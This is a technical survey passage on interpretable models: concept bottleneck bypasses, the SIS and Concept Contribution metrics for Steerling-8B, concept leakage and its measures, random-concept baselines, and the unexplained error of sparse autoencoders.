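The usual remedy for an incomplete list of concepts is a *bypass*, also called a side channel or residual connection, which carries information from the input to the prediction without going through the named concepts. It may be a list of unnamed numbers, a longer description attached to each concept, or a switch that selects which of several rules to apply to the concepts. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, one such design raised accuracy from 47.9% to 68.2% on the birds with 22 concepts, and from 68.2% to 91.8% on the animals with nine concepts.

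The trouble is that the model may then stop using the concepts. Debot and Marra measure this by running each model in two modes. With z for whatever the bypass carries, the ordinary prediction is

$$p(y|x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c|x)\,p(z|x)\,p(y|c,z)$$

In "bottleneck mode", they replace p(z|x) with p(z), which is the same for every input. One way to get p(z) is to average over the bypass values of all the training cases. The concepts are then the only route by which the input can affect the prediction. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the fraction of cases in which the predicted label stays the same:

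$$\text{SIS} = E_x\big[\mathbb{1}(y_x = \bar y_x)\big]$$

where y_x is the ordinary prediction and ȳ_x the prediction in bottleneck mode.

A test set gives only an estimate of this fraction. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance of an error of at least ε with n test cases is no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). Their example is an SIS of 60% on 1,000 cases, for which they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. Setting the bound to 0.05 gives

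$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. Even the usual normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives ±3.0 points. To get ±2 points from Hoeffding's inequality, they would need about 4,600 cases.

SIS is easy to understand but, like raw accuracy, does not correct for chance. A model that normally answers "yes" in 80% of cases gets an SIS of 80% if it always answers "yes" in bottleneck mode. SIS also ignores changes in confidence, so a prediction that goes from 51% to 99% when the bypass is switched off counts as unchanged.

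Debot and Marra tested five designs on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities labeled with concepts such as "blond hair", and on a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where the concepts (which digits are in the images) are enough to compute the sum. Heavy use of a bypass is therefore poor evidence that the list of concepts is missing something, since training for accuracy alone doesn't favor the concept layer over a bypass that works just as well.

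They then penalized any difference between the two modes during training. On the addition task, designs with a neural network after the concepts became accurate while making almost no use of the bypass. Designs with a linear or similarly simple final step were accurate only when they relied wholly on the bypass, because a sum of weighted scores cannot express every combination of concepts (exclusive-or is the standard example). The bypass had been supplying combinations of concepts already on the list.

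In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights were on unnamed bypass numbers without the penalty, but on concepts such as "gray hair" with it. Two earlier methods, which encourage use of the concepts but do not directly discourage use of the bypass, raised SIS less.

### Keeping the bypass from duplicating the concepts

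A bypass can duplicate information in the concepts as well as add information they lack. If a bird classifier encodes "red breast" both as a named concept and in its bypass, a user who corrects the concept to "yellow breast" leaves the copy unchanged, so the prediction may hardly change. Duplication also makes the concepts' share of the credit arbitrary, as with overlapping concepts in a regression. Here, the details of training determine which path predicts the shared variance.

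Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this *concept-residual overlap*. They found a significant amount of it in standard models on five datasets, including CUB and CelebA. They reduced it by minimizing the mutual information between the bypass and the concepts during training. This made the models rely more on the concepts and respond better to corrections, without reducing their accuracy. Debot and Marra warn that separating the two paths can greatly reduce accuracy in models with a simple final step, because the bypass in such a model has to carry combinations of the listed concepts, which can't be independent of those concepts.

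Marcou and colleagues keep the dependence and put it to use. Their model treats the concept scores and the bypass variables as jointly Gaussian, with means and covariances that it predicts for each image. When a user sets the concept scores to corrected values z_c, the bypass variables move to the mean that the Gaussian implies:

$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c)$$

where μ_c and μ_r are the predicted means of the concepts and the bypass variables, Σ_cc is the covariance matrix of the concepts, and Σ_rc contains the covariances between bypass variables and concepts. With one concept and one bypass variable, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 between them, a correction that raises the concept score by 2 also raises the bypass variable by 1.2.

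Training also penalizes wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. This penalty mattered more as the bypass grew. With 20 bypass variables, correcting the concepts raised accuracy with or without the penalty. With 500 variables and no penalty, correcting them left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the model scored the concepts about as well as before. With the penalty, correcting them raised the 500-variable model's accuracy about as much as the 20-variable model's.

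When the user corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose from 68.2% to above 90%. That is higher than the 84.9% that the true concepts give alone, so the bypass must contribute something useful beyond them. However, some of the rise comes from CUB assigning the same concepts to every photograph of a species, so a "correction" can reveal details the photograph doesn't show.

Barbiero and colleagues allow the bypass to duplicate concepts but prevent it from affecting how the concept model learns. Suppose a model has to recognize apples from their roundness and size, and a bypass also sees their texture. If texture is the easier clue, the bypass soon predicts the label by itself, and the concept part stops learning because little error is left to correct. Their one-way design therefore trains the concept model F on its own loss, as if the bypass r did not exist. The bypass has a separate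 loss:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{sg}[F(c)] + r(x),\; y\big)$$

The operator sg ("stop gradient") makes training treat F(c) as a fixed number, so the bypass learns to correct the concept model's errors but cannot change the concept model. Switching off the bypass leaves exactly the model that the concepts would have produced alone. As in a nested regression where the concepts enter first, the concepts get credit for everything they can predict, and the bypass gets credit only for what it adds.

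Barbiero and colleagues tested this on small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or word pieces). They compared perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, which is lower for better models. A model restricted to the named concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model, or over 2.3 nats more log loss per token. Adding a bypass closed most of the gap, and the one-way bypass did best among the models with a concept layer.

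They also changed concept scores and measured the effect on the predicted next word. With an ordinary bypass, the effect was about a third of what it was in the pure bottleneck. With the one-way bypass, it was about two-thirds. They had also trained the one-way model to respond to such changes in the same way with and without its bypass.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the one-way design preserves an interpretable model inside a more accurate one. With the bypass off, the model's perplexity was in the same range as the pure bottleneck's, so most of the improvement came from the bypass, which has no named concepts.

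### Steerling-8B

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64. Like other language models, it ends with a list of numbers h, from which a linear layer computes a score, or *logit*, for every token y in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit is relative to the others, the more probable the token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a module that splits h into three parts before this last step:

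$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

- k̂ is the sum of the vectors of 33,732 *known* concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it is present. They were named before training, and a separate model labelled about 11 billion pieces of training text with them.
- û is a similar sum over 101,196 *discovered* concepts, which the model learns without labels.
- ε is the residual, whatever is left of h.

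Because the last layer is linear, the logit splits in the same way. With W_y for the layer's weights for token y,

$$\ell_y = \hat k^\top W_y + \hat u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

The split is exact, with no approximation error, but that is true by construction. The residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the sum would be just as exact if k̂ and û were random numbers. Whether the parts mean anything depends on the training, which adds up four losses with equal weights during the main phase:

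1. The language modelling loss penalizes wrong predictions of the masked tokens.
2. The concept loss compares the known concepts' scores with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its scores k_t for the individual tokens into the probability 1 − ∏(1 − k_t) that at least one of them expresses the concept. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
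3. The reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts in the labels. This pushes ε towards zero.
4. The independence loss penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones. It detects only linear dependence.

Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it. For much of training, the true labels often replace the model's own concept scores, which makes it harder for the scores to carry information beyond what their names describe. The known and discovered parts still began to overlap late in the main phase, and a revised independence loss in the final phase reduced the measured dependence between them by 19%.

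Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, average between 48.2 and 67.3.

### The Concept Contribution metric

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction goes through the concept module with

$$\text{Concept Contribution} = \frac{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

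averaged over predictions on held-out text. Steerling-8B scores 0.876. A curve fitted to much smaller models had predicted 0.919 for the same amount of computing power. The difference looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it means that the residual's share is 12.4% instead of 8.1%, about half as large again as predicted.

The curve fit loosely, with an R² of 0.52 among the small models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) later separated the effects of model size and amount of training text. Separating them raised the R² of the fits from 0.49–0.75 to 0.62–0.94 across four interpretability metrics and two kinds of model. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore score differently, depending on how their developers divide it between model size and training text.

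The metric uses absolute values, so it is not a share of the logit, and it is not a share of variance either. Suppose the known concepts contribute +3 to a logit, the discovered concepts −2.5 and the residual +0.5. Concept Contribution is then 5.5/6, or 92%. But the two concept parts mostly cancel, so the logit is only 1.0 and the residual supplies half of it.

The training losses allow this kind of cancellation. If the known concepts' vectors overshoot h in some direction, the reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to subtract the excess. The independence loss depends only on deviations from the average, so it doesn't penalize a constant excess that the discovered concepts always cancel.

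The residual can also decide the prediction even when the score is high. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", the discovered concepts add nothing, and the residual adds 1 to "cat" and subtracts 1 from "dog". Concept Contribution is 5/6, or 83%, for each word. But only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and the concepts don't favour either word. If these are the only two candidates, the residual alone makes "cat" 88% likely. Computing the shares from the difference between the two leading words' logits would reveal this.

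### Known and discovered concepts

The metric's numerator includes the discovered concepts, which have no names when the model learns them, so the 0.876 doesn't show how much of the prediction goes through named concepts. Based on that figure alone, the named concepts' share could be anything from 0 to 87.6%.

In one experiment, Guide Labs compressed the table of discovered concepts' vectors to save memory. In models with about a billion parameters, this lowered Concept Contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the match between the known concepts and their names stayed the same. The compression changed only the unnamed, discovered concepts, so Concept Contribution can't be read as the share that named concepts explain.

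The number of concepts in use is another reason for caution. After the final phase of training, each logit draws on at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts. At those limits, four-fifths of the active concepts are discovered ones. Their share of the logit could be larger or smaller, since one strong concept can outweigh many weak ones. Guide Labs' released code includes a notebook that splits each predicted token's logit into known, discovered and residual contributions, so users can calculate the split for any text.

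People can try to interpret discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. Each discovered concept has its own vector, so people can look up which words it makes more likely. Any concepts that pass a naming test could then count towards the described part.

Barbiero and colleagues asked how many of Steerling-8B's known concepts are needed to account for the effects of small input changes on the list of numbers from which the model predicts. About 500 of the known concepts, or 1.5%, were almost enough. The computation excluded the discovered concepts, so the result shows how concentrated the known part is, but not how large it is compared with the rest.

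### Removing the residual

A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Like SIS, the test involves switching off a path and checking whether the output changes. It is better evidence than Concept Contribution that the model can do without the residual, because it measures the model's behavior rather than the size of terms that cancel each other. However, such benchmarks often require the model only to rank a few given answers, which may take less information than writing text.

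Training a model without a residual from the start had a much larger effect. In the billion-parameter experiments, this model had a Concept Contribution of 1.0 because it had no residual, but its loss was clearly higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Random guessing gives 25%, so training without the residual removed nearly half of the gain over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B for this reason.

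The two results are compatible. A model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards, especially if training randomly dropped it. The experiments also differ in size and tasks. But both keep the discovered concepts, so neither tests how well the model would predict from its 33,732 named concepts alone, which would require removing û as well as ε.

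## Information that a concept carries beyond its name

Named concepts fully describe a bottleneck model's predictions only if each score means what its name says. Suppose half of all essays pass, half have a clear thesis, and the two are unrelated. A model scores "clear thesis" from 0 to 1 like this:

| | Essay passes | Essay fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No clear thesis | 0.4 | 0.1 |

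Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so checking the model's yes-or-no answers would find no errors. The true yes-or-no label explains none of the variance in passing, but the score determines the result exactly, and even a linear fit on the score has an R² of 26%. The extra information in the score is called leakage, and crediting the variance it explains to "clear thesis" overstates how much the described concept explains.

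### Demonstrations of leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* describes three ways to train these models. In *independent* training, the concept scorer learns from concept labels, and the final step learns to predict the outcome from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, the final step learns from the finished scorer's outputs. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimizing the outcome error plus λ times the concept error. Joint training therefore favours slightly worse concept scores when they improve the prediction enough, which is more likely when λ is small.

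Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the three methods on 36,369 knee x-rays. The models had to predict the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts, or from just one of them. A single concept should predict severity poorly. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the ten one-concept models in the first column:

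| Final step uses | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the number and choice of concepts hardly affected the error. The true label for the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80, while the jointly trained score for the same concept gave 0.44, making the squared error about 30% as large. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models about as accurate as the true labels, but these models did better than the labels on nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that they also leaked a little information.

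In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed more clearly that sequential training doesn't prevent leakage. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always no, so the true labels contained no information. A second network used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even, with 69% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still varied with how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

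Another of their experiments left out a concept that the task needed. Each case had three hidden numbers, and the model had to predict whether at least two were positive. The only concepts were the signs of the first two numbers. These determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third number. The best possible accuracy from the true concept labels is therefore 75%, with an AUC of 0.875. (The paper puts the limit at about 83%, but its own network scored 75% on the true labels.) A jointly trained model with these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

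Scores can also leak information about one another. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a linear formula based on one concept score explains only about 80% of the variance in an output, because the true relationship is curved. Adding a second concept's score, which is purely a function of the first, lets the formula fit the curve. A regression would then attribute to the second concept variance that comes from the curved effect of the first.

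### Why arbitrary features explain variance

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no meaning whatsoever. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled each digit by the side it fell on. Then they predicted odd or even for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, using either the yes-or-no labels or a network's scores for them:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from labels | Accuracy from scores |
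|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw all the pixels scored 99%.

Suppose a network summarizes each essay in two numbers, a for vocabulary and b for argument. Someone computes two features, 2a + b and a + b, and gives them the unrelated names "mentions tractors" and "sounds Italian". Subtracting the second feature from the first gives a, and subtracting the first from twice the second gives b. A regression on the two features can therefore predict anything that a regression on a and b can, whatever the features are called.

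The same holds for a network that summarizes its input in d numbers, since d random weighted sums are almost certain to be enough to recover all of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer. If a linear formula with weights w predicts from the d numbers, and another linear formula tries to reproduce its output from k random weighted sums, the expected squared error is

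$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad (k<d), \qquad E(k)=0 \quad (k\ge d)$$

where λ_max is the largest variance of the d numbers in any direction. If they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the bound is exact, and k random features explain k/d of the variance in the formula's output on average. So 128 meaningless features would explain a quarter of what 512 numbers can predict linearly.

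In practice, far fewer than d features may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a network's activations tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. If the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random features are enough to recover them exactly. This is still true if each feature passes through a reversible function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, because the final step can undo the function.

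### Random words in image classifiers

Many image classifiers get their concepts from a language model, which lists visual features of each class. A model such as CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, scores how well each phrase fits an image. These scores are close to the weighted sums in the algebra above. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the listed features with random phrases of one to five English words. On photographs of 200 bird species, 512 random phrases gave the same accuracy as 512 features written by GPT-3, and 256 random phrases were not much worse.

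Accuracy with random words fell sharply when the list had only 64 phrases. Phrases that combined colours with "wings" did better than random words in short lists but worse in long ones, where it hurt that they all measure similar things. Yan and colleagues also selected 32 meaningful features that identified the species 60% of the time. The meaning of the words therefore matters when the list is short, and accuracy with a long list is poor evidence that its concepts are relevant.

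More recent classifiers have the same problem. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images using either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts. In a popular design, a first layer computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the image network's numbers, and a second layer computes a weighted sum of the scores. The two layers together amount to a single weighted sum, so the model can match a classifier that uses no concepts. When Tapli and colleagues made the first layer nonlinear, the model scored 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 60% with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

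*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) also found that random words did about as well as real descriptions. It studied CLIP without further training, using prompts that contain the class name. Adding descriptions written by GPT-3 raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 67.3% to 69.1%, and adding random words had about the same effect. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) notes that this works only when the class name is present. Most of the accuracy there comes from the name, whereas Yan and colleagues' random phrases worked because a trained final step could combine them.

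### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in each score with the information in the true label. With c_i for the true label of concept i, ĉ_i for the model's score, y for the outcome and H for entropy, their *concepts-task leakage* is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

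averaged over the concepts. It is 1 for the "clear thesis" score at the start of this section, because the score determines the result and the true label says nothing about it. *Interconcept leakage* (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Write N(u, v) for the mutual information of u and v divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. Then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

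Severe leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and every outcome perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true labels, the model trained with the larger λ remained as accurate as a final step trained on true labels, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than such a step. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score.

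CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information that several scores carry jointly. Suppose the decimals of two scores each encode a coin flip, and the flips match when the essay passes and differ when it fails. Neither score predicts the result alone, but together they determine it. CTL and ICL are both zero here.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that does detect such a code, because it treats all the scores together:

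$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c) = H(y\,|\,c) - H(y\,|\,\hat c, c)$$

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true labels and another on the labels plus the scores, then subtracting the second log loss from the first. This is the unique part of a nested regression, with log loss in place of squared error. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already used the same formula to compare scores with yes-or-no concepts. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as Makonnen and colleagues reduced the leakage. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

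*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares classifiers instead of estimating information. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the outcome, then trains linear classifiers to predict the outcome from the weakest concept, the weakest two, and so on, using either the model's concept scores or the true labels. If the scores predict the outcome better than the labels do, they must contain information that the labels lack. The measure, LEAK, is the average gap in performance between the two.

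These measures all need true concept labels, which classifiers with automatically generated concepts usually lack. They also don't show whether the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for another design, ECBM. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that retrains the whole model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations with one another but no longer relate to the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, whereas a model with automatically generated concepts leaked strongly, because its final step could predict the class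 from the exact values of the concept scores.

### Remedies and their costs

The strictest remedy combines independent training with yes-or-no concepts. The final step learns only from true labels, so it can't learn a code hidden in the scores, and rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals. Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL close to zero for these models. The 78% accuracy that Mahinpei and colleagues got from 100 random yes-or-no labels is consistent with this, because those labels were correct and contained the information themselves. Rounding prevents a score from carrying more information than its label, but it doesn't make a long list of labels relevant.

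How much independent training raises the error depends on the list of concepts. In the x-ray study, where ten concepts nearly determined the severity, it raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44. The increase is much larger when important concepts are missing, which is also when leakage is worst. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the final step was linear but the true relationship was not.

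One milder option is to increase λ. This reduces leakage, but only down to a minimum that depends on the type of score, and a very large λ makes the predictions worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty for any information in a score beyond what its concept requires. Srivastava and colleagues limit the average number of concepts the final step can use for each class, for example to five, because random features work only in large numbers.

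Even concepts on a short list can still carry information beyond their names. Srivastava and colleagues' method uses an object detector to look for concepts in each training image, but only the concepts listed under that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names with random text and found images that the model still classified correctly using one or two concepts. If a meaningless phrase is listed only for robins, the detector can find it only in training images of robins, so the phrase becomes another name for the class.

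A comparison with random concepts should therefore use the same number of concepts, assign them to classes in the same way and repeat every step of the training. The random set can then serve as the naive rule in a completeness score. In Tapli and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier without concepts scored 91.3%. The nonlinear model with relevant concepts achieved about 94% of that classifier's gain over guessing, but only about 81% of its gain over random strings. The 81% may be too low, because the real concepts also describe some of the variance that random strings predict.

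Feeding the model true concept labels avoids hidden codes, but people have to supply the labels. If a vision-language model supplies them instead, its mistakes matter even without leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random labelling errors tend to cancel out, while systematic ones, such as adding the label "clouds" wherever there is "sky", change what the concept score measures.

### The case for some leakage

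*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. It calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the score that a user changes when correcting a concept.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and a bypass of 500 unnamed numbers, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a form of leakage. Training included a penalty, similar to Marcou and colleagues', for predictions that were wrong when every concept had been corrected. The model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the bypass. The two models scored the concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights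 in the two models' final steps. On average, 4.3 of the five were on the same concepts, almost as many as between two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). When the model with the bypass was trained without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

Parisini and colleagues worry more about what happens when a user corrects a score. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also unknowingly change the information about spread. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition rules this out, but it is hard to verify that a model meets the definition. A good response to corrections is not enough to show this, because Parisini and colleagues found that some models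 trained with corrections encode extra information about the outcome in the representation that a correct answer selects.

The two sides also want different things from a model. Someone who needs an accurate classifier that responds to corrections has good reason to prefer the one with 73.3% accuracy. The 47.6% figure is the relevant one for measuring how much the 22 concepts describe, because the other 26 points come from the bypass, which has no named concepts.

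## Sparse autoencoders and the variance they leave unexplained

The designers of the bird classifiers built named concepts into them. Most large language models have no concept layer, so describing their activations requires finding concepts after training. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of *features* and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A high explained variance means that the features rebuild the activations well, but it takes a separate test to find out whether people can say what the features stand for.

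### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation a into a list z of feature strengths, most of which are zero, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate activation â:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, the two b terms are constants, and σ sets weak entries to zero. The dictionary often has 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

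Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3.2, 4.1), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the SAE can use only one feature, the third works best, with a strength of 5.2. This gives (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.01. The second feature alone would give (0, 4.1), with a squared error of 10.24.

The original training loss adds a penalty on the total strength of the features:

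$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also shrinks the others. In the example, the strength that minimizes the loss is 5.2 − λ/2 instead of 5.2. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and has no penalty, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold and penalizes the number of active features. Researchers call the average number of active features L0.

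### Explained variance and prediction loss

The usual score is the explained variance of the activations, but some papers calculate it differently. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) divides the squared error by the total squared length of the activations, without subtracting their mean, and warns that what is customarily called "explained variance" is then a share of squared length. The choice matters because a few tokens, including the first one in every text, have activations ten to a hundred times as long as any other. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the rest, it supplies about 91% of the total squared length. The score then depends mostly on how well the SAE reconstructs that token's activation.

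The second score measures how much the model's log loss on the next token rises when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the rest of the network run as usual.

The two scores can diverge because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones the later layers use. Suppose activations vary in two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second affects the prediction. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the prediction depends on, while one that reconstructs only the second explains 1% and leaves every prediction unchanged.

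Papers often report the rise in loss as "loss recovered", which compares it with the rise caused by setting the activation to zero. This baseline is very easy to beat. If the normal loss is 2.0 nats, the loss with the SAE is 2.5, and the loss with zeros is 10, the SAE recovers 94%. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) instead extrapolated from published scaling curves to convert the rise in loss into lost training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. In the comments, Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers, and Neel Nanda noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find.

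In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) could make the comparison without extrapolating because they used Pythia 160M, a small open model whose developers had published copies saved at many points in training. With one SAE inserted, the model performed about as well as a copy that had seen only 10% of the training data.

### Larger dictionaries and the error floor

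A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, so its error should be smaller. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that a power law with a constant term fitted the relationship best:

$$\text{error}(n) = E_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where n is the number of features. Suppose the floor E_∞ is 20% of the variance, and the part above it halves with every tenfold increase in n. An SAE that leaves 30% unexplained would then leave 25% with ten times as many features, 22.5% with a hundred times as many, and never less than 20%. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain a dense component, such as random noise, that no sum of a few features can capture.

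Researchers still train large SAEs, but some now pursue goals other than full coverage. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved much of its effort to work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaving models, so the shift is not itself evidence about the floor.

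### Predicting an SAE's errors

The most detailed study of the unexplained part is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). They used published SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through each model and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each text, whose activations are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations per model. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and measured R² on the other 97,000.

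The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. It explained 70–95% of the variance, with lower values in the first and last few layers. The full activation predicted error size better than the activation's length, the model's loss or the token's identity did, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity was the better predictor.

This makes sense if the error consists mainly of features that are missing from the dictionary. Suppose three missing features point in perpendicular directions and are either off or on, with strengths of 2, 3 and 1. If the first two are on, the squared length of the error is 4 + 9 = 13. A linear formula that gives the three directions weights of 2, 3 and 1 also produces 2×2 + 3×3 = 13, and it is right for every other combination too. The prediction is less accurate if the strengths vary. When each follows a Poisson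 distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation between the formula and the squared length is 3/√11, or about 0.90, for an R² of 82%. (The paper gives 0.73 because of a slip in the last line of its arithmetic.)

The second regression predicted each component of the error. Its R² ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as dictionaries grew or used more features per activation. Shrinkage alone does not explain these predictions, although the reconstructions were about 10% too short. If the regression had only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted errors would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activations. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

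An SAE always makes the same error on the same activation, so a flexible enough model could predict the whole error from the activation, including the part that the regression misses. The R² measures only how much of the error is a linear function of the activation.

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly, so the errors of a small SAE, which takes less compute to train, can help predict what a larger one will miss.

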